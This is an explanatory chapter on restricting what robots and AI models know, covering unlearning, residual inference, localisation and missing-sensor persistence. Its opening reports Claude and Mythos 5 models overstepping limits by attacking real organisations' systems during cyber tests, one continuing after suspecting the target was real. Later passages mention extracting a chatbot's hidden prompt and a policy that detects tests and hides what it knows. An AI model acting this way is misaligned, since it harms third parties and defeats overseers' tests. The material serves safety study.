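Telling a robot that it is in a test when it isn't can be much more dangerous than hiding a test from it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, involving software agents rather than robots, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

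Anthropic's staff also didn't know that the models were online. They found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and announced them in July 2026. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August they found a fourth incident, from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. An operator who gives a robot false information can thus believe it too, and may not notice the error until long after the robot has acted on it.

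A simple calculation shows why such an error is dangerous. Suppose the courier can gain 5 points by driving through a crowded lobby at full speed, which would do 1,000 points of harm on average if the people are real and none if they are simulated. If p is the probability it gives to the people being real, the expected value of speeding is 5 − 1,000 × p. If the courier puts p at 50%, it expects to lose 495 points by speeding, so it slows down. If its operator tells it that the lobby is simulated and p falls to 0.1%, it expects to gain 4 points, so it speeds. It should slow down unless it is at least 99.5% sure that the people are simulated.

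The false instruction doesn't fully explain what the Claude models did. Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* reports that one of the older models continued its attack after suspecting that the target was real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

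A separate incident at AISI supports this view. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while it tried to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. More accurate information would therefore not have been enough to make these models safe.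 Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

A robot could make the same mistake with more direct physical consequences. Developers often run the same control software in a simulator and on the machine, with a setting that specifies which one is in use. If the courier's policy has learned that simulated collisions are harmless and someone leaves the courier on the simulator setting, it could drive into a patient. The opposite mistake, taking a simulator for the hospital, only makes the courier drive more carefully than it has to. Developers can prevent the dangerous mistake by penalising collisions equally in both places and never letting the setting change the robot's speed limits or its distance from people.

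## Restricted information that the robot still has

Hiding a test from a model may stop the model from mentioning it while its network still registers a test, as the experiment on QwQ-32B suggested. This is called partial removal, where a system still has the restricted information or still behaves as if it did. In the simpler form, the operator closes the channel that brought the information in, but the information stays in the system.

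If the hospital removes its courier robot's positioning module so that the robot won't know which ward it is in, the robot may still get that information in other ways. The fleet server may have the robot's last position and send it with the next job. The robot may work out its position from its wheel and laser readings. Or its developers may have trained its policy in that same hospital, so that the network has memorised the corridors. Each of these sources needs a different remedy.

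### A chatbot that denied knowing its users' locations

In April 2023 the social media company Snap began giving all Snapchat users a chatbot called My AI, based on OpenAI's language models. *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location* (Kahn and Robison, 2023) describes screenshots posted by a user, in which the chatbot denied knowing the user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's. The two reporters got similar results. David An, a software developer and mathematics student, got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. They contained the user's city, the local time and a direction not to mention the location unless it was particularly relevant.

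Snap's *An Explainer* (2023) states that My AI collected no new location data but used the location that people had already allowed Snapchat to use, for example to show them to friends on a map. Snap added that when someone stopped sharing their location, "it may take a little time" for the change to reach the chatbot. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Snap didn't specify how long.

The hidden instruction limited what the chatbot disclosed, but the chatbot had the city throughout. The delay is a fault in a real restriction, because the chatbot can still use information that arrived before the user closed the source.

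A robot could have the same fault. Suppose the operator disables the courier's positioning module at noon, and the fleet server attaches the last known position to a job it sends at 12:10. If the courier has driven 600 metres since noon and logged its movements, it can use dead reckoning from the old position to estimate its current one with an error of only about 6 metres. Deleting the server's copy at 12:15 would be too late, because the courier has already used it to update its state estimate.

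An expiry time on stored readings helps only if the information goes out of date. A patient's position in the corridor is useless after a minute, but their room number may stay correct for weeks.

The Snapchat case also shows that asking a system what it knows is a poor check. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher, told Kahn and Robison that the chatbot wasn't lying, because lying requires intent and a chatbot only puts together likely words. Its denial was therefore weak evidence about what data it could access. Asking about McDonald's was a better test, because a correct answer depended on the location. An operator could similarly test a courier robot by asking it for the nearest lift.

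### Mapping a house without seeing it

Even after every copy of restricted information is deleted, a robot may be able to work it out from the remaining data. This is called residual inference. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied how much a simulated robot could recover about a house it couldn't see.

Their agents were cylinders 1.5 metres tall in three-dimensional copies of real houses. Each had to reach a point described relative to its start, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. At each step, it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees, or stop. Its only sensor measured how far it had moved and turned since the last step. It had no camera, touch sensor or map. A run succeeded if the agent stopped within 20 centimetres of the target in at most 2,000 steps.

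The blind agents succeeded 95.1% of the time in houses they had not trained in. An agent with a depth camera succeeded 94.0% of the time in another study. The blind agents took longer routes, with a path efficiency of about 63% compared with 83% for the agent with the camera, where 100% means always taking the shortest path.

The agents navigated by following walls and remembering what had happened. They had no collision sensor, but an agent that tries to move 25 centimetres and moves much less has probably hit something, and the network in effect learned to detect this. Wijmans and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect collisions from the agent's memory, and it was right 98% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With only ten of the memory's 3,072 neurons, accuracy was still 96%.

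The memory also contained information about the layout. After an agent had reached its target, the researchers copied its memory into a second blind agent and sent it from the same start to the same target. The second agent took shortcuts and had a path efficiency of 85%. It did equally well going from the target back to the start, so the memory was more than a list of moves to repeat.

The researchers then trained a separate network to draw a floor map from an agent's memory. The maps were rough, overlapping the true ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent that had moved along the same paths. The network also relied on how houses are usually laid out. When an agent had followed one wall, for example, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

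The agents recovered information about their surroundings, but they did not have to recover their position. They sensed their own displacement at every step, with no simulated wheel slip, so they always knew where they were relative to the start. The result suggests that removing a camera may not keep a robot from learning a floor plan, but it does not show that a robot could recover its position after an operator removes its positioning module.

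An operator could prevent this inference by erasing the memory, but the agent needs that memory to do the task. Agents with no memory of earlier steps almost never reached the target, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps.

Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of floor maps in the memories of agents with depth cameras. They suggest that those agents had easier ways to solve the task than building a map. If so, a policy retrained without a camera could store more about a building's layout than the policy it replaced.

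### Maps that identify a home

A robot often has to send data to another program, such as a route planner in the cloud, and its operator removes the sensitive parts first. In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) tested what the recipient could infer from the remaining data. They used 120 simulated household scenes and kept 20 of them for the final tests. The robot's own software had full information about each scene, but the planner received only a map of the free floor space, without any objects, in one of three formats.

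The planner found a route in all 1,000 trials in each format, and the routes were equally direct. Xu and Ayday then tried to match a distorted copy of each map to the right one of 20 scenes. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. They repeated the test on a second set of 120 simulated houses.

| Map format | What the planner receives | Matched, first set | Matched, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Free space with true positions and distances | 97.0% | 100% |
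| Normalised | The shape of the free space, without its true scale or position | 53.2% | 57.3% |
| Topological | Which places connect, without any distances | 78.2% | 49.7% |

An operator can't assume that a more abstract map is safer. The topological map, which resembles a metro map, leaves out the most detail, yet in the first set it was easier to match than the normalised map. The pattern of connections can be distinctive. In the second set the normalised map was easier to match, but the difference was within the margin of error.

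These percentages don't measure how often an attacker could recognise a real home. Each distorted map came from the same data as the original, whereas an attacker would probably have maps from different days, with furniture moved and doors in other positions.

Xu and Ayday also tested a robot that fetches objects. Giving the planner an object's name reveals what the robot is fetching, so they replaced the name with the region where the object was. The robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time, while an attacker's score for identifying the type of object fell from 1.000 to 0.077. (The score averages accuracy over all the types, and always guessing the most common type would give about 0.005.) But the planner still had the layout of the scene, from which the attacker could infer the type of room with a score of 0.644, compared with 0.100 for guessing. Hiding the object's name made no difference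 to this.

Rounding can also protect one fact and leave another exposed. The planner received unlabelled boxes showing each obstacle's position and size so that it could avoid collisions. Rounding these figures to one decimal place reduced the attacker's score for identifying objects from 0.704 to 0.556, and the planner's collision-checking score from 1.000 to 0.950. The attacker still identified the type of room perfectly.

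A test can underestimate how much private information a map reveals if it uses only part of the map's data. Xu and Ayday's attacker tried to infer whether a scene contained private objects. It scored 0.405, slightly worse than guessing, when it used only some of the data in the metric map, and 0.928 when it could use the whole map. A hospital that ran only the first test would have concluded that the map was safe to send.

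Movements can reveal information too, as they could at the nuclear site. *What does my knowing your plans tell me?* (Zhang, Shell and O'Kane, 2018) gives the example of a robotic wheelchair that avoids occupied bedrooms. A therapist who follows its movements and knows its plan may learn which bedroom a guest is in. In the same way, a courier that has no camera but receives the routes of the others in its fleet could infer that a ward door is closed when they all start taking the detour.

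### Locating a photograph

The blind agents worked out their surroundings from their own movements. A robot with a camera but no positioning module may be able to work out its location from what it sees, because current AI models are good at identifying where a picture was taken.

In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave several models street photographs without the location tags that a phone adds. GPT-5 correctly named the country for 98.8% of them, the state or province for 91.3%, the city for 32.2% and the street for 13.5%. On a set of 500 images described by Georgia Tech, the best model was right 90% of the time, compared with 96% for a team that included some of the world's best players of location-guessing games. *GeoAgent* (2026) found that leading models already did better than six amateur players at locating themselves while moving through street views.

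A robot can turn and look around, so interactive tests are closer to its situation. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 23 models explore street scenes by rotating the camera, zooming and moving, with no coordinates, map or internet. On 42 rounds from the world championship of the game GeoGuessr, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, equivalent to an error of about 207 km. The better of the two finalists averaged 4,770 points, or about 70 km. The finalists had a map to mark, but only a minute per round.

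The best model kept 98% of its score when the researchers removed the top or bottom half of every image. When they stopped it from moving, its score on the championship rounds rose to 4,646. Weaker models lost much more, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only a third of its score with half images. Whether cropping a camera's view hides a robot's location from it therefore depends on the model that controls the robot.

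A location estimate with an error of 207 km is too coarse for enforcing a geofence or finding the way back to a base, but a captured or stolen drone's software could still use it to work out which country it is in. Signs can give a much more precise location. When Mao and colleagues asked models to name the street, the five that were best at naming places were right between 27% and 45% of the time. A robot that has a street map and reads one street sign can then track its position by dead reckoning.

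Removing the most obvious clue from a photograph may not hide where it was taken. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a model placed a photograph in Columbus, Ohio, mainly because of a row of luxury shops. When they removed the main shopfront, the model used other clues to reach the same answer. When they instead added a plaque naming the Cuban writer José Martí, the model changed its answer to Coral Gables, Florida. Their software automates such edits and reduced GPT-5's success at naming the city to 9.5%.

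This is a reasonable way to protect a holiday photograph, but a robot acts on its images. A planted sign could mislead it, like the false "open" reading at the ward door. The editing is also slow. The software makes three versions of each picture, each taking about 25 seconds, while a robot's camera may deliver 30 pictures a second.

### Facts that remain in a trained network

A network can also have learned the restricted information before the operator decided to restrict it. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single house, it memorised the shortest paths there. It reached every target in that house and none in other houses. Taking a map away from such an agent would not remove its knowledge of the house, which is stored in its weights.

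Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular information from a trained network without training a new one from scratch. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term, counts unlearning as successful only if the resulting network matches, at least approximately, one trained without the data in question. Suppose a hospital's courier robot learned to keep its distance from people partly from videos of patients, and a patient asks the hospital to remove those videos. A network trained without them might be worse at keeping its distance, and if so, a network that has unlearned them should be worse too. If the hospital insists on keeping the skill, it is suppressing or editing the information, which may be useful but doesn't meet this definition of unlearning.

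Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition for a single fact:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer to a question, θ is the network's weights after training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The paper's example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the organization had been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

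A network can stop reporting a fact and still not meet this definition. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) analyses a network that reports which features are present in an input and has been trained to stop reporting one of them. For example, a number inside the network might be positive when the courier's camera shows a trolley and negative when it shows a face. Deleting the number would stop the network from reporting either. Training can instead change the output so that negative values no longer affect it. The network then reports only trolleys, but the number is still negative for faces, and a small change could restore the face reports.

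Deeb and Roger test whether a network still contains hidden facts by retraining it. Suppose a hospital courier robot's network has learned the four-digit codes of 100 storerooms, and the hospital has tried to make it unlearn them. A tester retrains the network on 80 of the codes and then asks for the other 20. The codes are unrelated, so training on 80 doesn't make the rest easier to guess, and a network without them would almost certainly get all 20 wrong. If it gets 18 right, it still had those codes before the retraining, which only undid whatever was blocking the answers.

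Deeb and Roger did this with language models, using facts such as the years of historical events. They tried three kinds of unlearning and kept only results where the model stayed good at other things. They then compared the unlearned model with the original:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-back facts after retraining / accuracy of the original model on the same facts after retraining

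For facts the models had learned in their main training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every method. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for some of that accuracy, but most of the information had stayed in the weights.

An operator might accidentally restore a fact that the robot was trained to forget. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that rephrasing a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy on unlearned material more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored the original accuracy almost completely. A routine software update to a courier robot could have the same effect.

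Ranjan (2026) argues in *VLA-Forget* that changing only the vision part or only the language part of a robot's vision-language-action model is often not enough for unlearning. Forgotten behaviour can also return when engineers store the model's weights with fewer digits, a common way to fit a large network onto a robot's computer. Ranjan's method reduced this return by 55% compared with strong existing methods. A hospital should therefore test the compressed network that runs on its courier robot.

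Test results also depend on which facts the tester chooses. Many tests add invented facts to a finished model and then remove them. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that two models that process images and text lost such facts quickly, but lost knowledge from their original training much more slowly. A method that removes an invented patient's details from a network may therefore fail to remove a real patient's. Deeb and Roger had seen signs of the same problem.

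### Leaving the information out of training

A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed every document containing two or more blocklisted words, about 8% of the main training set. The models' other abilities didn't suffer. A few hundred steps of retraining usually undo safeguards added after training, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of retraining on the forbidden topic.

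A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could answer from a text given to them, for example by a search tool. Similarly, a courier whose network never learned the storeroom codes can still use a code that comes with a job.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and made models actively worse at the restricted subject during training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which increased the model's errors on them. Then they counted how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered one. For their largest models, with about a billion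 parameters, the results were:

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Undoing the last method took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with the size of the model. But 2 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's original training text, so an attacker with the weights and some medical articles could still undo the method with little training. The model also lost some ability in biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

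Filtering looks much weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, but the two studies measured different things. A model may learn to predict medical prose fairly quickly by picking up its vocabulary and style, but it needs specific facts to answer questions about particular laboratory methods.

Most hospitals buy their robots' neural networks already trained, so they can't choose the training data. They can ask the maker what data it left out, and they can refuse to let it train the next version on their recordings.

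### What would close each route

| Where the information remains | What removes it | How it can return |
|---|---|---|
| In a copy on the robot or a server | Deleting every copy, and stopping other programs from sending new ones | From a backup, or with the next job |
| In other data the robot receives | Removing or coarsening those data too, or limiting what the robot remembers | Through a model that is better at inference |
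| In the weights of a trained network | Training a network without the information | Through retraining, or in a message to the robot |

Copies are the easiest to deal with, because an engineer can list the programs that store a reading and check each one. Inference is harder to prevent, because the robot often needs the data it infers from to do its work. The courier can't deliver anything without its wheels and laser, and the readings from those are enough to locate it on a map. Its operator could remove the map, but would then have to guide the robot from outside.

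Inference also gets easier as models improve. A hospital might test its courier robot and find that the current software can't tell from the camera which city the robot is in, then install an update that can, with the same sensors and the same restriction. The operator therefore needs to repeat the test after every change of model.

To test whether the robot has information about the present, such as the courier's position, the operator can apply Deeb and Roger's idea directly by changing the fact and watching whether the robot's behaviour changes with it. If the courier names the nearest lift correctly in ten different places, it is getting its position from somewhere. A single correct answer proves little, since the courier may always name the same lift, and some models confidently describe images they never received.

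## Acting as though the missing information were still there

A courier robot that names the same lift wherever it stands has a different fault, called persistence. It no longer has its position but still acts as if it did. The restriction has protected the secret, because a thief who captured the robot could not learn its current position from it. But the robot may endanger the people and equipment around it, because it acts on a position that may be wrong.

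### The kidnapped robot

Suppose the courier is blocking a second-floor corridor, so a porter moves it to the third floor on a trolley. The courier's wheels don't turn, so dead reckoning registers no movement and its state estimate still puts it on the second floor. Roboticists call this the kidnapped robot problem and trace it to *Error Correction in Mobile Robot Map Learning* (Engelson and McDermott, 1992). *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (Thrun, Fox and colleagues, 2000) describes it as harder than starting without a known position, because the robot may firmly believe that it is somewhere else.

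The rule that updated the courier's belief about the ward door shows why. With only two floors to consider, it is easiest to write the rule with odds, meaning the probability of the third floor divided by the probability of the second:

new odds = old odds × p(z | third floor) / p(z | second floor)

Say the courier gives the second floor a probability of 0.999, so the odds that it is on the third floor are 1 to 999. The floors look much alike, so each laser reading is only twice as probable on the third floor as on the second. After nine readings the odds are 512 to 999, and the second floor is still more probable. The tenth reading raises them to 1,024 to 999, which makes the third floor more probable. If the courier had started with equal probabilities for the two floors, it would have favoured the third floor after one reading and given it a probability of 99.9% after ten.

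The more confident the courier is, the more readings it takes to undo that confidence. At 99.9999% it would need twenty, and if it had given the third floor a probability of zero, no number of readings would help, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. If the operator has switched off the laser, no readings arrive and the courier stays 99.9% sure.

Many localisation programs, including HOSBOT's, track a limited number of candidate positions. As the position estimate becomes more certain, the candidates gather in one place. If somebody then picks the robot up and moves it, there may be no candidates near its new position. In simulations by Thrun and colleagues, the standard program never recovered from such a kidnapping. A simple remedy is to scatter some random candidates over the map at each step, so that no place is ruled out for good. Thrun and colleagues instead placed some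 candidates at positions consistent with the latest sensor reading, and weighted them by how well they fitted the earlier position estimate.

They tried this on data from Minerva, a robot that guided visitors around a Smithsonian museum in 1998. They altered the record of its movements so that the robot lost its position about once every 100 metres. Their program cut the share of time Minerva was lost by up to 70% compared with the standard program, and by 32% compared with random candidates.

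Recovery also depends on which readings the program accepts. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011), in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, studied data from another museum guide, Rhino, whose laser often hit visitors instead of walls. They compared two filters. One accepted only readings that confirmed the robot's current belief about its position. The other rejected readings that were almost certainly shorter than the map predicted, since a person standing in front of a wall shortens the measured distance. They then altered the data to turn and shift the robot at random moments without informing the localisation program. In the crowded museum, the results were:

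| | No filter | Accept only confirming readings | Reject short readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lost, original data | 26.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Time lost, with hidden moves | 39.5% | 72.8% | 7.8% |
| Average time to recover from a hidden move | 269 seconds | 1,310 seconds | 235 seconds |

The two filters performed equally well until the robot's belief was wrong. The first filter then threw out the readings that would have corrected that belief. A drone has the same weakness if it rejects satellite fixes that don't match its dead reckoning. If somebody carries the drone to another town, it will reject the true fixes too.

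### Reaching for a bottle that isn't there

An engineer can find the kidnapped courier's false belief in its state estimate. A vision-language-action model may have no such estimate, and the outdated information can be part of a movement it learned in training.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In one task the arm has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the place where it usually stood and closed its gripper on empty air. When they put a tin of alphabet soup there, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a string of random letters, the arm still went for the salad dressing.

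The researchers tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks. When they moved the objects or changed the task, success fell to zero or nearly zero in most cases. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks after they moved the objects.

Reaching for the missing bottle is a clear case of acting as though it were still there, since the camera showed that it wasn't. The results with nonsense instructions are weaker evidence, because a model can work out the task from the picture if that scene appeared with only one task in training. It may therefore still have the information removed from the instruction.

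Giving the model a new task in a familiar scene is a better check, but the result depends on which instruction the tester supplies, because a model that receives the old instruction and does the old task is following its instruction. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that π0.5 averages about 1% on such tasks on the official leaderboard. In an independent test that used the instruction stored with the new task, the model scored 26%.

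### Memorised movements and how to prevent them

These models' training encourages them to memorise movements. LIBERO has 50 human demonstrations of each task, with the objects in almost the same places every time. A model that repeats the demonstrated path therefore does as well in training as one that looks for the bottle. The standard test uses nearly the same layout, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

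One remedy is to train the model on scenes where a memorised path fails. Singh and Kanjilal generated about 130,000 new demonstrations with the objects and furniture in random positions. They also gave their model, RageVLA, an explicit list of the objects and their positions. Across the tests with moved objects or new tasks, RageVLA averaged 55%, while the best of six earlier models averaged 11%. Singh and Kanjilal did not vary the objects' colours and textures, and RageVLA's weakest result came on a test that changed the objects' appearance.

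The list also helps an operator who wants to restrict the robot, because the operator can remove an object's position from it. The operator would also have to withhold the camera image, or the model might find the object there.

Another remedy is masking, or hiding part of the input during training. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MaskVLA*, found that a two-armed robot's policy relied too heavily on its overhead camera and largely ignored the cameras on its wrists. They blacked out the overhead image at random moments in training, for example 10% of the time, and restored it for actual use. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 63.0% to 79.8%. The largest gain, from 6% to 66%, was in stacking three bowls under changing light and among distracting objects. They measured only success, not whether the policy would stop reaching for an object that was gone.

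Developers can also avoid demonstrations altogether. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model by trial and error, rewarding it only when it completed a task. The model reasons in writing before each movement. It succeeded 57.4% of the time on new tasks in familiar scenes, compared with 74.4% on standard tasks. Tang and colleagues report a 0.75% success rate for π0.5 on the new tasks, but the 26% from the independent test is probably a fairer comparison.

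### Descriptions of missing images

Models that answer questions in words can show persistence too. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them, without any pictures, to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described a picture without expressing any doubt more than 60% of the time. The researchers call these answers mirages. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

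The problem got worse when the researchers gave the models a common instruction, to base their statements on the visual evidence. Most of the models then gave mirage answers 90% to 100% of the time. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rate sharply. A courier robot's software might add such a line to every message, even when the operator has disconnected the camera. The model could then report that the corridor is clear without having received an image of it.

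Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Guessing explains part of this, since one test consisted of yes-or-no questions and others were multiple choice. The wording of a question can also give away the answer. The researchers trained a model on chest X-ray questions without showing it any X-rays, and it scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average.

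The two results concern different kinds of partial removal. An invented number plate is an example of persistence, because nothing in the question could have supplied the number. A correct answer about an X-ray may be residual inference, since the question can give the model useful information.

Mirage answers may have two causes. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of two openly available models answering questions with the images present. They used probes of this activity to identify answers that closely matched those the same model gave without the image. On radiology questions, the best probe distinguished these answers from others about 96% of the time, but it did less well on other subjects. The researchers suggest that a model sometimes answers from patterns in wording and sometimes forms a false internal picture. Removing giveaway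 wording from the training data could reduce the first problem but probably not the second. They have not yet shown that the two causes are separate.

It isn't clear how often the newest models give mirage answers. Asadi and colleagues found that a newer version of a model could give them more often than an older one. Models noticed missing images more often in ordinary chat apps than through the programming interfaces a robot would normally use, so an operator should run the test through the robot's own connection.

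### A test that separates the two

Changing the hidden fact while the sensor stays off can show whether the robot still has information about it, and also whether the robot is acting as though it did. If the robot behaves the same way whatever the true value, it is probably acting on an old value or a fixed assumption.

Suppose the operator has disconnected the camera that the courier used to see whether the ward door was open. The operator sends the courier on 20 trips, with the door open for 10 and closed for 10, in random order. On each trip, the courier can drive to the door or take the detour.

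| Drives to the door when it is open | Drives to the door when it is closed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 trips | 1 of 10 trips | It still has information about the door |
| 9 of 10 trips | 9 of 10 trips | It acts as though the door were open |
| 1 of 10 trips | 1 of 10 trips | It lacks the information and takes the cautious route |

The first pattern is very unlikely to be luck. If the door made no difference and the courier drove to it on ten of the 20 trips, its choices would match the door's state this well only about once in 1,800 tests. The operator can then block other sources, such as the laser or other couriers' routes, one at a time until the pattern disappears.

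The second pattern could be persistence or a sensible guess. With the payoffs used earlier (10 points for choosing an open door, −10 for a closed one and 2 for the detour), driving to the door is better whenever it is more than 60% likely to be open. If the door is open on nine days out of ten, a courier without a camera should drive to it. To tell the difference, the operator can keep the door closed for several days. A courier that was guessing should switch to the detour after enough failed trips, if its software learns from them, while one repeating a memorised route will keep going to the door.

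Changing what the policy receives is sometimes easier than changing the robot's surroundings. Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in RageVLA's list of objects but left the camera images correct. Success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the model was relying heavily on the list. A policy that only replayed memorised movements would have done equally well with the shuffled list. Asadi and colleagues propose comparing a question-answering model's answers with and without the image. If the answers hardly differ, the model isn't using the image.

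The test can miss information that the robot has but doesn't use for the task. For example, the courier might have the door's state in its log and still take the detour every time because a rule requires it. A policy that detected the test could also deliberately avoid using the information.

The tester can also mistake memorised information for persistence. Suppose the courier's network memorised a storeroom code before the hospital restricted it. The tester changes the code, and the courier enters the old one. This looks like persistence because the courier doesn't follow the true value, but the network contained the real code until the tester changed it. Someone who stole the network before then could have opened the storeroom. For facts like this, the operator also needs the retraining test that Deeb and Roger used. Some facts, such as the city the hospital is in, can be changed only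 in a simulator.

Finally, the way the tester makes the change may give the robot a clue. If a nurse walks past the courier to close the door, the robot might respond to the nurse. The tester should make the change out of the robot's range, and walk past on the other trips too.

### Whether to tell the robot about the restriction

A robot that knows a reading is missing can stop relying on the old one. In the kidnapping example, telling the courier that somebody has moved it leaves it with the easier problem of starting lost, which Fox and colleagues call the wake-up problem. The courier can then discard its 99.9% belief and find the right floor after one or two readings instead of ten.

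The same applies when an operator switches off a sensor. Say the courier was 95% sure that the ward door was open when the courier lost its camera, and the door is now open only half the time. If the courier keeps its old belief, it expects 9 points from driving to the door but averages zero. If the operator tells it that its information is out of date and it returns to 50% confidence, it takes the detour and earns 2.

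Language models also become more cautious when told that an image is missing. After Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. On a test covering 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in only five. The lower accuracy is a drawback if the operator wants the best guess, but a courier robot that has no image of a corridor should usually ask for help or slow down.

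Telling the robot that its supervisor sensor is off could prompt it to look for a substitute, such as the corridor lights, if it would gain by misusing the missing information. A courier that learns by trial and error might find the lights anyway, in which case silence would only delay the discovery. The case for silence is stronger when the restriction hides the existence of something, such as an off switch or a test, because telling the robot about the restriction would reveal that there may be one.

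A notice can also reveal the restricted fact. Suppose a tenth of the hospital's corridors are private, and the operator switches the camera off only in those. The courier can then infer from "camera off" that it is in a private corridor, even if it has no other information about its position. If the operator also switches the camera off in a random tenth of the other corridors, and the courier spends equal time in each corridor, the probability that a corridor with the camera off is private falls to 53%. Switching the camera off everywhere would reveal nothing, but the courier could no longer use the camera.

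I think an operator should normally tell the robot which reading is missing and since when, but not the hidden value or why it is hidden. The exception is when the robot must not learn that the restriction exists.

Telling the robot that its camera is off helps only if the notice changes what it does. A model that carries out the same movement even when its instruction is "xxx" would probably ignore "the camera is off" too. A model that often follows new instructions, like the one Tang and colleagues trained, is more likely to respond. The operator can check by running the same trips with and without the notice. If the courier behaves identically, a separate program should slow or stop it whenever the camera is off.

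## What a restriction costs in capability

A courier robot that responds sensibly to a missing camera may still do its job worse. Losing free information can lower the best result a rational robot can expect to achieve, but can't raise it. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because no software can use information the robot doesn't have. The rest depends on how the developers trained the robot.

### A limit on every possible policy

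In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) derive a limit on how well a robot can do a task with a given sensor, whatever policy it uses. They measure reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If the robot can only succeed or fail at a task, the average reward is its success rate.

The limit depends on two quantities. One is the mutual information between the sensor's reading z and the true state x, measured in bits:

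I = average of log₂ [ p(z | x) / p(z) ]

Here p(z) is how often the reading occurs overall, and p(z | x) is how often it occurs in that state. If the two are always equal, the reading reveals nothing about the state and I is 0. R₀ is the best average reward the robot can get without sensing, by choosing its actions in advance.

Suppose the courier has one attempt to deliver a sample to the correct room out of four, all equally likely. Guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, so R₀ is 0.25. Now suppose a radio signal reliably indicates whether the room is on the left or the right of the corridor, with two rooms on each side. The signal is "left" half the time overall, but always when the room is on the left, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 and the signal carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The courier must still guess between two rooms, so its success rate is 0.50.

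Majumdar and colleagues convert bits into a limit on success with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability p is from another, q:

D(p, q) = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The inverse divergence is the largest p whose divergence from R₀ is no greater than the sensor's information:

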